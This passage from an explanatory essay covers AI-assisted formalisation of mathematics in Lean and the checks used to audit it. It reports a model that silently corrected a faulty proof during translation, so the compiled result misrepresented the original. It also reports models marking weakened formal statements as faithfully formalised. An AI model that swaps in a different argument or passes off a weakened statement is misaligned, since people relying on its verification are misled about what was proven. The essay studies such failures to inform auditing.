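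Formalisation can also reveal a missing assumption. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has one type for ordered lists and another for unordered collections. To define a function on unordered collections from one on lists, the author must prove that reordering the list does not change the value. No such proof exists for the shortened sum, so the author has to use lists and specify how the orders of neighbouring datasets are related. Someone who starts with lists and ordinary deletion makes that choice too, but may not notice it.

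*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes similar errors in recent work on fast multiplication. An AI agent wrote 12^(1/7), which is about 1.43, but Lean treated 1/7 as whole-number division and rounded it down to 0. The expression became 12⁰, or 1, without warning. The agent also proved two theorems about 1152² pairs of input vectors before checking a project file, in which 1152 was the number of coefficients of a polynomial. Both theorems were true and Lean had accepted them, but they described the wrong object.

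A model can also repair an argument while translating it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ -1. The written proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is -1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. Asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled. The theorem is true, but a user who wanted to know whether the written proof was right would have drawn the wrong conclusion. An altered derivation could pass in the same way if the model replaced the edited line with the standard one.

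Bastounis and colleagues found a smaller mismatch between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One estimate in the paper uses four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean version uses five. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, but it does not verify that estimate as printed. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the printed estimate is wrong.

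They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. A person can still compare the limits of one short sum.

### Checking the formal statement

*An Auditable Harness for AI-Assisted Lean Formalization* reports a small 2026 pilot that checked statements as well as proofs. Two models from the GPT-5 family each made two attempts at proving each of six lemmas about differential privacy, 24 in total. Lean accepted 21. One failure used a lemma that does not exist, and the other two had errors in their proof commands. An audit confirmed that all 24 attempts kept the assigned statement and its definitions, so none succeeded by proving something easier.

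The statements were already written in Lean, so the pilot does not show how well the models translate into it. All the lemmas were standard results that the models had probably seen in training. With 24 attempts, a perfect record is also consistent with a model that changes the statement up to about 12% of the time.

When models compare a formal statement with its source, they can accept a weakened statement or fail to recognise a faithful one. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from a tool called LeanTrail, in which 17.9% of the items that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as formalised had weakened statements. GPT-6 Sol marked no weakened statements as formalised, but it recognised only 52.4% of the properly formalised items. A person therefore still needs to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

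Software can shorten that reading. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the parts of a project that can affect the meaning of its main theorems. The tool reduced the material to read by 99% in a project made up mostly of proofs, but by only 27% in one made up mostly of definitions.

The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 by checking the statement and the proof separately. The proof has about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. As Mickus and Petkevičius explain, the reviewers confirmed that its final statement and the definitions it depends on matched the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, and ran independent checkers over the whole proof. Mathlib's version was older than the proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

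A newly written privacy claim has no trusted formal version to compare it with, and its proof may not describe the software that people run. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) therefore combines several checks on one private classifier. A Lean proof covers the sensitivity bound and the composition of privacy losses. Automated tests check that the code prepares each row of data independently of the others, and an optimiser searches for neighbouring datasets that produce the largest change. The optimiser can handle datasets too large to enumerate, but it may miss the worst pair. A person still has to check whether the objects in the Lean proof match the running code.
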